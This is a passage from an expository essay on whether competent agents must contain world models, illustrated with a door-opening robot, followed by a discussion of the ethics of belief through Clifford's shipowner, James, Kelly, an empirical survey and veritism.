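| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The error bound of 0.71 in the top row is uninformative, because any estimate of a probability of 0.5 is within 0.5 of the true value. But the bottom row shows that an agent must encode an accurate model even if it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy, provided it achieves that rate on goals of depth 1,001.

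The formula is conservative, because an optimal robot that switches at 35 out of 50 locates P to well within 0.07 in either direction. For deep goals and small failure rates, the paper proves that the error scales roughly as 1/n plus a term proportional to δ/√n.

The guarantee is weaker for rare events. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that pushing the door wakes the dog. At depth 101, the maximum error for an optimal robot is about 0.014, larger than the probability itself. The dog has a 61 per cent chance of sleeping through 50 pushes, so the robot will bet on "at most k" for every k, as it would if the dog never woke. An agent can therefore be competent at all these bets without distinguishing a rare accident from an impossible one.

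Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that these goals are unnatural. Few owners would ask a robot to get through a door more than 35 times in 50, and requiring an agent to answer every such question well more or less amounts to asking it for the probabilities. *General agents contain world models* replies in part that the proof needs only a small set of simple goals, and that other tasks would probably work as well. The theorem is persuasive about an agent that can handle any goal of a given depth, but less so about a robot that does a few household jobs well.

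### Agents with only immediate goals

The same paper proves that an agent whose goals all concern the very next step need not encode any transition probability. Suppose the robot can push or pull the door, and its only goal is to be in the kitchen one step later. It needs to know only which action is more likely to work, so it will push whether the probabilities are 0.9 for pushing and 0.2 for pulling, or 0.03 and 0.02.

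The proof considers a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal for immediate goals, whatever the probability of success, so an observer who sees an optimal policy for these goals cannot rule out any probability between 0 and 1 for any single transition. But for longer goals, the robot has to compare combinations of several outcomes, and which combination is most likely depends on the actual probabilities.

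### Recovering a model in practice

The paper that proves the theorem also tests a simplified version of its procedure on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents were trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, and for each length ten agents were retrained on different runs. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of these agents.

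| Depth of goals | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked well when their average regret was low. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the formula.

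Asking about goals deeper than 50 barely helped, probably because the remaining error came from the agents themselves. After 10,000 steps, an agent has tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, so it would typically misjudge a probability of 0.2 by about 0.03.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the containment claim than it may seem, because every agent had an explicit model and planned with it. The procedure did recover the models from the agents' choices alone, but the researchers had built those models into the agents. Agents trained without an explicit model would have been a harder test.

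### Average performance and hidden facts

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a similar theorem that assumes a limit only on the agent's *average* regret over a set of tasks, and that also covers agents that choose at random. His argument starts from how much a wrong bet lowers the agent's chance of success. Suppose a robot bets on whether a door will open, and its success rate is 95 per cent of the best achievable. If the door opens nine times in ten, the robot bets wrongly about 6 per cent of the time. If the door opens 52 per cent of the time, it bets wrongly 65 per cent of the time. An agent with low regret must therefore get questions right when one outcome is much more likely than the other, but not when the odds are close.

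*General agents contain world models* left open what happens when the agent cannot see everything relevant. Nayebi shows that such an agent needs a memory that distinguishes certain histories. Suppose the door looks the same whether someone has oiled it or rain has swollen the wood, but it opens nine times in ten after oiling and one time in ten after rain. A robot that remembers which happened can win 90 per cent of its bets on whether it will open. A robot whose memory treats the two histories alike must bet the same way after both, so if the histories are equally common, it wins only half its bets. If the tasks include enough bets like this, an agent with low regret must have a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

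These simple bets do not reveal how likely the robot thinks an outcome is. A robot that always bets on the door opening might put the probability at 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi constructs two worlds in which the best bet is the same for every question, although some of the probabilities differ. When some facts are hidden, the experimenter cannot rely on repeated attempts to tell such worlds apart, because the robot may be unable to return to the same hidden state.

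She can instead let the robot choose between betting on the door and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Varying that chance serves the same purpose as varying the price of the ticket on horse A. Suppose the door opens with probability 0.73, and she offers ten lotteries with chances of 5 per cent, 15 per cent and so on up to 95 per cent. An optimal robot prefers the door to seven of the ten lotteries, so she estimates the probability at 0.7. Nayebi proves that the average squared error with K lotteries is at most 1/(4K²) plus twice the average regret. For an optimal agent and ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05.

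Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions that its tasks never test. If every door in the house opens nine times in ten, a robot that always bets on opening will do as well as possible without telling one door from another. A constant response works here, as it did in the insulated room, because the task never calls for a different one. Nayebi therefore assumes that the tests include enough confident bets on each side. He also shows that, under further conditions, agents must sort their histories into the same groups if they do nearly perfectly on the same tasks and draw no unnecessary distinctions.

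### Models that predict only what matters for reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error from rewards. Two models of its environment are *value-equivalent* if they predict the same rewards for the policies under consideration, even if their other predictions differ. A model can therefore leave out whatever does not affect those rewards and still be value-equivalent to a more detailed one.

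Suppose a ramp takes the robot to the kitchen with probability 0.7 and to the pantry with probability 0.3. Each room has a charging point worth 10, so the expected value of using the ramp is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10. A model that always predicts the pantry gives the same expected value. Its error in each transition probability is 0.7, but it makes no error about reward, so a robot that plans with it will choose as well as one that plans with the true probabilities.

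More generally, write V(s′) for the total reward the agent can expect from state s′ onwards. If a model P̂ gets the immediate rewards right, it is value-equivalent to the true probabilities P when

Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

for every state s, every action a and every V that matters to the agent. Usually many different models satisfy this for a single V. Each additional V is a further constraint. If the pantry's charging point is worth only 6, using the ramp is really worth 8.8, but the model that always predicts the pantry gives 6. In a world with 20 states, 19 suitably different functions V are enough to rule out every model except the true one.

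A specialist and a general agent differ only in degree. A robot whose only goal is to recharge can rely on a model that is badly wrong about where it will end up. The goals in *General agents contain world models* include reaching each room separately, so a general agent must distinguish the kitchen from the pantry.

### How much one policy reveals

Harwood and colleagues measure how much an observer can learn about the world from an agent that pursues only one goal. The observer starts by treating every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns which policy earns the most reward. If there are n states and m actions (n here is not the depth of a goal), she gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the world.

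With m actions and n states, there are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state. Harwood and colleagues prove that nearly every possible world has exactly one best policy, and that each policy is best in an equal share of the possible worlds. The shares are equal because swapping the effects of two actions turns a world where one is best into a world where the other is. Learning which policy is best therefore rules out all but 1/mⁿ of the possible worlds.

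In a world like the one in the experiment, with 20 states and 5 actions, the policy provides 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits, of information about the world. A full description would need 1,900 separate probabilities, so the policy reveals very little of it. The amount is the same for any reward that depends only on the state and differs between at least two states. It is also the same whether the agent discounts future rewards, adds them up over a fixed period or maximises their long-run average.

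The result applies even to an agent that considers only the next step, as long as it might start in any state. This is consistent with the theorem about immediate goals, because a policy can carry information about the world without fixing any single probability. For example, an observer who learns that pushing a door works better than pulling it can exclude half of all possible pairs of success probabilities, which is one bit of information, but the probability for pushing could still be anything from 0 to 1.

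A controller stuck on low carries as much information by this measure as one that responds to the weather. An observer who knows that low heat is best in every state knows something about the room, but much of that information comes from knowing that the policy is optimal. Someone who found the same controller in a scrapyard, without knowing that its policy was optimal, would learn nothing about the room it came from. *General agents contain world models* similarly assumes that the agent is competent. Its procedure will return numbers for an incompetent robot too, but they are guaranteed to describe the actual door only if the robot is competent.

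Harwood and colleagues' result applies only to an agent that is exactly optimal, has no memory and chooses without randomness. They leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy carries.

### When the environment changes

The agents discussed so far can handle new goals in a familiar environment. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to a sufficiently wide range of changes in its environment must have learned a *causal* model, which represents what affects what. *General agents contain world models* argues that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

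Suppose the hall is damp on exactly the days when the kitchen door sticks. While the house stays as it is, the robot only needs to know that the two go together, whatever its goal. Then the owner buys a dehumidifier. If damp makes the door stick, drying the air will free it. If the hall is damp because the stuck door keeps out warm air from the kitchen, the door will keep sticking. The robot's old transition probabilities are compatible with either explanation, so it needs to know more to do well after the change.

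Nayebi notes that Richens and Everitt make stronger assumptions than he does, since they limit the worst-case regret and exclude random policies. He also points out that competence at his tasks does not require knowing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose that pushing and pulling the door each work half the time, and the robot has just pushed without success. If the door is sometimes loose enough for either action to open it and otherwise stuck, pulling would have failed too. But pulling would have worked if exactly one of the two actions always opens the door and which one varies. Each action has the same probability of success under both hypotheses, so knowing those probabilities exactly is not enough to tell whether pulling would have worked.

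### Containing a model without using or improving it

These theorems all concern what a competent policy encodes. They do not show that the agent uses a model, believes it, or keeps improving it.

An engineer could measure every door in the house, work out the best action for each goal and history up to depth 101, and store the answers in an enormous table. Her robot would look up each action without predicting anything, because she had already done all the predicting. The experimenter could still recover P from the robot's choices. *General agents contain world models* notes that its theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

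Plausibly, no real robot could hold such a table, and any device small enough to build would have to work out its actions from something like a model. But this argument rests on facts about memory and computation that are not part of the theorem. Researchers test whether a neural network uses what it encodes by changing its internal representation of the world and checking whether its actions change accordingly.

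The theorem also leaves open whether the agent believes anything. If the experimenter assumes that the robot has a model and does well by that model's standards, she can use the same questions to recover the robot's own estimate of P, whether or not it is correct. This is useful if she already thinks the robot has beliefs, but it cannot show that the robot has them. Savage's theory has a related limitation. It can assign credences and utilities to an agent whose preferences are consistent enough, but those credences need not match the world.

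The theorem doesn't cover improvement because it assumes that the transition probabilities never change. Suppose someone oils the kitchen door, and P rises from 0.7 to 0.95. The robot with the table still beeps at k = 4, which now succeeds 23 per cent of the time, while flashing the light would succeed 77 per cent of the time. The robot is no longer competent at this goal, so the theorem no longer applies to it. Like the satellite navigation unit with the closed bridge on its map, it still contains a model, but the model is out of date.

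An agent that has to stay competent while doors change must respond to evidence of the changes, but only as far as its tasks require. A robot that never faces a goal deeper than 11 can leave P rather vague, just as a seller can rationally stop testing prices before she knows the demand for her product.

The theorem does connect competence with accuracy in one way. *General agents contain world models* concludes that an agent cannot learn to achieve a wide range of long-term goals without learning a world model, even if the training method doesn't explicitly include one. An owner who wants her robot to manage goals of depth 1,001 therefore has a reason to want it to encode more accurate probabilities. But the robot doesn't have to discover them itself, since the engineer could measure the doors again and print a new table.

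## Clifford's shipowner: truth-seeking as a means and as a moral virtue

Nobody would blame the household robot for failing to measure the doors again, but people often blame each other for not checking their facts. The English mathematician Clifford turned this complaint into a general moral rule in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), which opens with the story of a man about to send a shipload of emigrants to sea.

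The ship is old and not well built, and it has often needed repairs. The owner has heard doubts that it is seaworthy, which make him unhappy because an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that it has come safely through many voyages and storms. He trusts Providence to look after the families on board, and he puts aside his suspicions about the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

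### What an inspection is worth to the owner

Clifford gives no figures, so these are invented. There is a 10 per cent chance that the ship is unsound, in which case she will sink unless the owner repairs her. Repairs cost 20 and always work. If she sinks, the insurer pays her full value.

| Policy | Expected loss to his purse | Expected loss if the deaths count as 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sail without repairs | 0 | 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 |
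| Repair without inspecting | 20 | 20 |
| Inspect, and repair only if unsound | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 |

If the owner cares only about money, he should sail without repairs whatever an inspector might find. A free inspection is worth 0 to him, like any evidence that cannot change a choice. If he counts the passengers' deaths as a loss of 10,000, he should repair the ship even without an inspection. An inspector would find repairs unnecessary nine times in ten, so a free inspection would cut his expected repair bill from 20 to 2 and is worth 18.

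The chance that the ship is unsound is the same whether or not the owner cares about the passengers, but he has a reason to inquire only if he does. His uncertainty alone therefore gives him no reason. If he has a duty to inquire, it comes from what he ought to care about.

He need not care very much before an inspection becomes worthwhile, and beyond a certain point caring more makes no difference.

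| Loss he assigns to the deaths | What he would do without an inspection | Value of a free inspection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | sail | 0 |
| 20 | sail | 0 |
| 100 | sail | 8 |
| 200 | either | 18 |
| 10,000 | repair | 18 |

Above 200 he would repair the ship anyway, so an inspector could save him only the cost of unnecessary repairs. If the inspector charged 19, a conscientious owner should have the ship repaired without finding out whether she needed it, because he owes his passengers a safe ship and inquiry is one way to provide it.

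The insurance removes his selfish reason to inspect the ship. An uninsured owner whose ship was worth 500 would expect to lose 50 by sailing without repairs. A free inspection would be worth 18 to him even if he never thought about the passengers.

Suppose that an owner who does count the deaths talks himself into thinking that the chance of a sinking is only 1 in 1,000. At that credence, sailing without repairs has an expected loss of 10, half the cost of the repairs, so he sails. At his original credence, the expected loss was 1,000. An inspection is still worth 9.98 to him, but he would no longer pay 15 for one, though he would have before. If he became completely certain that the ship was sound, an inspection would be worth nothing to him.

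We can still criticize the shipowner using expected utility theory. He began working on his own beliefs while he still had the doubt, and by the credence he had then, doing so carried a large expected loss. This criticism does not apply to the purely selfish owner. His doubts made him miserable, and he lost nothing by getting rid of them, since the insurer paid for the ship.

### Guilty even if the ship arrives

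Clifford then supposes that the ship was sound after all and made many more voyages. He asks whether this would lessen the owner's guilt and answers, "Not one jot"; the owner would only have avoided being found out.

Expected utility theory supports part of this. It evaluates a choice by the credences the agent had when she made it, so a safe arrival does not turn an expected loss of 1,000 into a good decision. With these figures, nine in ten owners who take the same risk never learn that they chose badly. But Clifford condemns the owner's *belief* as well as his decision, because the owner "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him."

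In a second story, the members of a society accuse their neighbours of stealing children to convert them. A commission clears the accused and finds that the accusers could easily have discovered the truth if they had investigated fairly. Clifford thinks the accusers would be just as guilty if a later inquiry found the charges were true.

One might object that only the owner's actions were wrong, and that he may believe what he likes provided he has the ship examined. Clifford accepts that even a man who cannot shake off a conviction can choose whether to act on it, so certainty does not release him from the duty to investigate. But he doubts that anyone who holds a strong belief, or even wants to hold it, can investigate as fairly as someone in doubt. A confident owner might, for example, hire a surveyor who passes every ship. Clifford adds that beliefs guide later actions even if they have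 no immediate effect, and that each careless belief makes a person readier to accept others like it.

Clifford also denies that any belief is a private matter. People inherit their words and ways of thinking from earlier generations and pass them on, so a careless belief can spread to others. He compares credulity to theft. A thief may do his victim no harm, since the victim might have used the money badly, but he makes himself dishonest, and a society of thieves would cease to be a society. Similarly, an unsupported belief may be true, or may never affect what the believer does, but accepting it makes him credulous and encourages other people to lie to him. He concludes that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence."

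Most of Clifford's argument concerns consequences, so he too treats careful belief largely as a means. But the ends belong to society, and the shipowner has a duty to form his beliefs carefully even if he does not care about those ends.

The argument also depends on the empirical claim that every unsupported belief, however trivial, weakens the habit of testing beliefs. Clifford offers little evidence for this claim, and by his own rule he should not believe it without sufficient evidence. The shipowner would also be guilty under a narrower rule that covered only beliefs on which other people depend.

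The rule does not require a person to investigate a question if he is willing to have no opinion on it. Clifford imagines a busy man who protests that he has no time to study the arguments on some question, and replies that the man should then have no time to believe. Similarly, the cook who has thrown her egg away need not take it out of the bin to see if it was good, as long as she doesn't claim to know.

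The rule also doesn't prevent people from acting. Clifford thinks people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence does not yet justify belief, partly because acting produces more evidence. An owner who is 90 per cent sure that his ship is sound, on evidence that supports exactly that much confidence, does nothing wrong by repairing it anyway.

It is harder to say how much evidence is sufficient. The ship's past voyages gave the owner some evidence that she was sound, since a badly unsound ship might have sunk already, but weaker evidence about how she had aged since. With a loss of 10,000 at stake, he would have to be more than 99.8 per cent sure of her before sending her out without repairs. If he counted the loss as only 100, 80 per cent would be enough. These are thresholds for action, and Clifford offers no corresponding threshold for belief.

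### James and the risk of missing the truth

The philosopher William James replied to Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1896). He pointed out that wanting to believe truths is different from wanting to avoid errors, because someone who believed nothing would avoid every error but also miss every truth.

A simple scoring rule, which is not James's own, makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose a true belief scores 1, a false belief scores −L, and having no opinion scores 0. Someone with credence p in a claim should believe it if p is above L/(1 + L), because the expected score of believing it, p − L(1 − p), is then above 0. The threshold is 1/2 if an error is as bad as a true belief is good, 0.9 if it is nine times as bad, and 0.99 if it is 99 times as bad.

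In these terms, Clifford gives L a very high value. James thought that evidence could not settle how high L should be, and that Clifford's preference expressed a horror of being duped. He compared that preference to a general advising his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

James's argument covers only what he called genuine options, in which both alternatives seem like real possibilities to the person, she cannot avoid choosing between them, and the choice is momentous. It also requires that the evidence cannot settle the question. He had religious faith chiefly in mind, and thought that scientists could usually wait for the evidence. His argument does not excuse the shipowner, because a surveyor could have settled whether the ship was sound.

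James also noticed that some beliefs help make themselves true. A few robbers can loot a whole train because each passenger expects nobody to back him up if he resists. If the passengers all believed the others would join in, they would all resist, and the belief would be correct. Likewise, someone who refuses to trust a new acquaintance until she has proof that he likes her may never give him the chance to like her.

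Clifford could answer that a passenger can stand up without believing that the others will follow. The passenger can judge the chance to be 60 per cent and decide that the risk is worth taking. This answer works when the action alone is enough, but not when success depends on conviction, for example if people follow only a leader who shows no doubt.

### Curiosity, usefulness and duty

In his 2006 essay *Why Truth?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, discusses curiosity, usefulness and moral duty as motives for seeking the truth. A cook who wonders about the egg in the bin is curious, and a bettor listens to the forecast because it is useful. In Yudkowsky's account, people have a moral motive if they believe that truth-seeking matters to society and is therefore everybody's duty, which is close to Clifford's view.

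He is wary of the moral motive but does not reject it. People who learn rules of thinking as duties may learn bad rules, and when they get a wrong answer they can insist that they behaved properly instead of learning from the mistake. His example is Mr Spock in *Star Trek*, who gives the ship a 2.234 per cent chance of survival, although it survives about nine times in ten. If Spock always gave that estimate, his average Brier score would be about 0.86. Always saying 50 per cent might seem less logical to him, but it would score 0.25, which is much better.

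Someone who seeks truth because it is useful has a check on her methods. A bettor with bad forecasts, for example, loses money. This check works poorly for the shipowner, because the ship usually comes home, and when it doesn't, the passengers and the insurer suffer the loss. If feedback is rare or the losses fall on other people, a rule that owners follow as a duty may prevent more deaths than leaving them to learn from experience. Yudkowsky also accepts deliberate rules, because people need them to reason better than they would by instinct.

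### Evidence about things that do not matter

*Epistemic instrumentalism* is the view that people have reason to believe what their evidence supports because doing so promotes their aims. Intrinsicalists hold that people have such reasons whatever their aims. Müller and Díaz, in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, trace part of instrumentalism's appeal to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Relations between means and ends seem easier to fit into a scientific picture of the world than basic facts about what people ought to believe.

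The philosopher Thomas Kelly raised an influential objection in 2003. He does not care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, and a true belief about it would not help him achieve any of his aims. But if he stumbled on strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he would have a strong reason to believe it, just as strong as if he had been trying to find out.

Kelly also discusses truths that people would rather not know. Suppose a woman is about to see a film when a friend blurts out the ending. She had good reason to avoid hearing it, since knowing the ending spoils the film. But once she has heard it from a reliable friend, she has reason to believe it, even though believing it will spoil her evening.

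Kelly's objection is compatible with Good's theorem because it concerns what to believe once one has evidence, while the theorem concerns whether to get evidence before a decision. An agent could follow the theorem whenever she decides what evidence to gather and still think that evidence gives her reasons for belief that do not depend on her aims.

One instrumentalist reply, from Christopher Cowie and Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen, appeals to aims that a person *should* have, whether or not she has them. On Steglich-Petersen's version, evidence alone only permits a belief. It gives her a reason to believe if she also has a practical reason to find out the truth, as the owner of a lawn repair kit has reason to find out whether it harms the environment. This handles the shipowner well, because he ought to want to know whether his ship is safe. Steglich-Petersen accepts the implication that someone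 who ignores evidence about Russell's handedness may do nothing seriously wrong. He also admits that his theory is harder to fit into a scientific picture of the world, because it relies on facts about what people should aim at.

Michelle Dyke argues that a social group that wants its members to have accurate beliefs will adopt standards for forming them, and that each member then has reason to follow those standards even if she does not share the group's aim. This resembles Clifford's idea that beliefs are common property, but Dyke does not talk of sin as he does.

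Other replies point to what a person might need later. Hilary Kornblith argues that whatever people want, they must work out the consequences of their choices, even when buying a toaster, and they need accurate beliefs to do it. Mark Schroeder adds that beliefs are connected, so a mistake about the number of Jupiter's moons might lead to other mistakes, and eventually to trouble buying a pair of shoes.

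The bettor who did not know the ticket price in advance fits Kornblith's argument, because any gain in accuracy was worth something to her. But how much a gain is worth depends on the stakes and on how likely the belief is to affect a decision. If there is one chance in a million that Russell's handedness will ever settle a $100 bet, knowing it is worth at most a hundredth of a cent. Kornblith's reply can therefore explain why Kelly has *some* reason to believe that Russell was left-handed, but not why that reason is as strong as his evidence.

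The film is a harder case for this reply, because a remote chance that the ending will matter later does not seem to outweigh a spoiled evening. An instrumentalist can answer that the habit of believing reliable friends is worth far more than one film, and that the film-goer cannot suspend it for an evening. This is plausible, but it justifies the habit without showing whether she would have any reason to believe her friend if she could make an exception.

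### A survey on trivial evidence

The debate relies heavily on what philosophers find obvious about these cases, so Müller and Díaz asked other people. In their first study, 189 people in the United States each read one of three short stories about a woman who learns a fact she has no interest in. In one, a reliable friend tells Nancy that the official drink of Delaware is milk. In another, Francine passes a sign stating that the Wagner family gave the city a tree. In the third, Romy overhears that the 323rd entry in the phone directory of Wichita, Kansas, is Alfred Jules Ayer.

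The participants first answered four true-or-false questions, which tested whether they accepted Kelly's assumptions about such cases. They then rated a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A second study used the same stories with 301 new participants and three reworded statements.

More than half of the participants (109 in the first study and 174 in the second) rejected at least one of Kelly's assumptions. The most common disagreement was about whether the woman would prefer a true belief about the matter to a false one. Kelly assumes she would not, but 69 people in the first study and 106 in the second thought she would. People may find it hard to imagine someone who is indifferent to the truth.

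For the main analysis, Müller and Díaz kept only the participants who agreed that the woman had reliable information, no interest in the question and no preference for a true belief about it. The table gives their average ratings, and how closely their ratings of each explanation correlated with their ratings of "she ought to believe it". A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no linear relationship.

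| Statement, in short | Average, study 1 | Correlation, study 1 | Average, study 2 | Correlation, study 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She ought to believe it | 5.50 | | 5.63 | |
| She should prefer to believe in line with the information | 4.99 | 0.55 | 4.70 | 0.39 |
| It matters to her community or social group | 5.69 | 0.37 | 4.05 | 0.14 |
| Otherwise she may make bad decisions later | 4.32 | 0.05 | | |
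| Otherwise she may form other false beliefs | 3.93 | 0.13 | | |
| She ought to, whatever anyone's preferences | 4.39 | 0.38 | 4.82 | 0.27 |

These participants tended to agree with Kelly that the woman ought to believe what she has heard. When Müller and Díaz considered all the explanations together, only the statement about what she *should* prefer predicted that verdict in both studies. They take this to support Cowie and Steglich-Petersen's view. The replies that appeal to future decisions and other false beliefs did badly in the first study.

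The support is weaker than it looks, because an intrinsicalist could also agree that Nancy should prefer to follow her information. Müller and Díaz acknowledge this but think it unlikely to explain their results, partly because people agreed less with the intrinsicalist statement. That was true in the first study, but in the second, average agreement was slightly higher for the intrinsicalist statement (4.82 against 4.70).

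Müller and Díaz give their final samples as 88 and 152, but their tests of whether people agreed with Kelly's verdict match samples of 80 and 127, the numbers left after removing everyone who rejected any of the four assumptions. The average ratings are almost the same either way. Müller and Díaz did not ask participants in either study about films or other truths that people would rather not know, and a survey cannot show whether the popular judgement is correct.

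### Valuing truth for its own sake

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard defends *veritism*, the view that truth is the fundamental good of inquiry. He connects it with *intellectual virtues*, character traits such as conscientiousness, humility and courage in thinking. A skill can serve any purpose, so a forger and a historian may be equally good at dating documents. An intellectual virtue also requires the right motive, and on Pritchard's view the virtuous person wants the truth for its own sake. Wanting the truth may also lead her to make better decisions, but that is not her only reason for wanting it.

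A common objection is that veritism makes all truths equally valuable, so that someone who memorised the Wichita phone directory would have achieved more than someone who understood one law of physics. Pritchard replies that valuing truth does not mean collecting as many truths as possible. He argues that a person who loved the truth would prefer truths that help her understand the world. Critics may suspect that this reply relies on a second value, such as understanding or importance, because valuing truth alone cannot explain her preference.

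The philosopher Catherine Elgin criticises veritism on different grounds. In *True Enough*, she argues that good science depends on claims that scientists know to be false. A physicist who treats gas molecules as points that do not attract one another understands changes in the gas's pressure better than someone who has a long list of true but disconnected measurements. Elgin thinks such falsehoods are more than temporary substitutes for the truth because they help people see what matters. A veritist can reply that the physicist believes only that many gases behave much as if their molecules were points, which is true. The two sides would then disagree about whether her understanding consists of such true beliefs or partly of the model itself.

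Written standards of conduct can mix moral and practical reasons for seeking the truth. One example is *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have. It discusses honesty as part of being broadly ethical, and includes "continually tracking the truth and refusing to deceive yourself" in the practice of honesty. Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence, even if official bodies disagree.

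Anthropic gives several reasons for honesty. It is a core part of human ethics, people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them, and a healthy flow of information in society depends on it. Claude also talks to so many people that even one lie that seemed justified could damage their trust in Claude later. The first reason is moral. The others, like much of Clifford's argument, mostly concern effects on other people. Good, by contrast, argues that evidence helps an agent choose well by its own standards.

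### Where the accounts disagree

On the instrumental account, a truth matters if knowing it could improve a decision, now or later. If the shipowner is insured, the state of his hull can therefore be irrelevant to him. Clifford would not accept this, because the owner has formed a belief on which other people's lives depend. For Pritchard, a truth can be worth knowing even if no decision depends on it, but that does not make every trivial truth worth pursuing.

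The accounts agree more closely on when to stop inquiring. An owner who would have to pay 19 for an inspection should repair the ship without one, and Clifford's rule allows this as long as the owner doesn't claim to know that the ship was unsound. It also allows the shopkeeper to stop testing her high price, as long as she keeps her small remaining credence that the price is good. She would break the rule if she stopped testing and then persuaded herself that nobody would ever pay that price. Clifford holds that stifling a doubt is always wrong, and that nobody should treat an inquiry as permanently settled. Pritchard's conscientious inquirer may want to keep inquiring even when there is no further practical benefit, although she can have other things to do.

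The instrumental and moral accounts of truth-seeking disagree most sharply about self-deception. James describes a mountaineer who can escape only by a dangerous leap, and who is more likely to make it if he believes he can. Suppose he has a 60 per cent chance if he estimates his chances honestly and an 80 per cent chance if he is certain of success. If he has no other way down, then on the instrumental account he should make himself certain. But if there is also a path that is 90 per cent safe, certainty would lead him to leap when he should take the path. Self-deception is therefore safer after a choice than before it, though even then it may affect later choices.

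Clifford forbids the mountaineer's certainty, since the evidence supports at most 80 per cent confidence. He could point out that people who practise believing what suits them may start doing it in other situations. That is a reasonable worry about a shipowner with many voyages ahead of him, but a weak objection to someone who will die if he hesitates. Pritchard can take a middle position, counting the certainty as a failure by the standards of inquiry while accepting that saving the mountaineer's life matters more.

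On the instrumental account, an agent can be irrational, but there is no separate notion of guilt. The selfish owner is not at fault on this account, because his choices served his aims perfectly. An instrumentalist can condemn him only by adding a claim about what aims people should have, as Cowie and Steglich-Petersen do.

Clifford blames people for how they came to believe something. He accepts that the shipowner may have been unable to think otherwise by the time the ship sailed, but holds him responsible because he had knowingly worked himself into that state. An owner who paid for a careful inspection that wrongly found the ship sound would be innocent, even if everyone drowned. Clifford does not exempt people in humble positions, since labourers and parents also pass on beliefs. But he hesitates over people brought up to dread doubt and to think that their salvation depended on what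 they believed, and he asks who taught them this.
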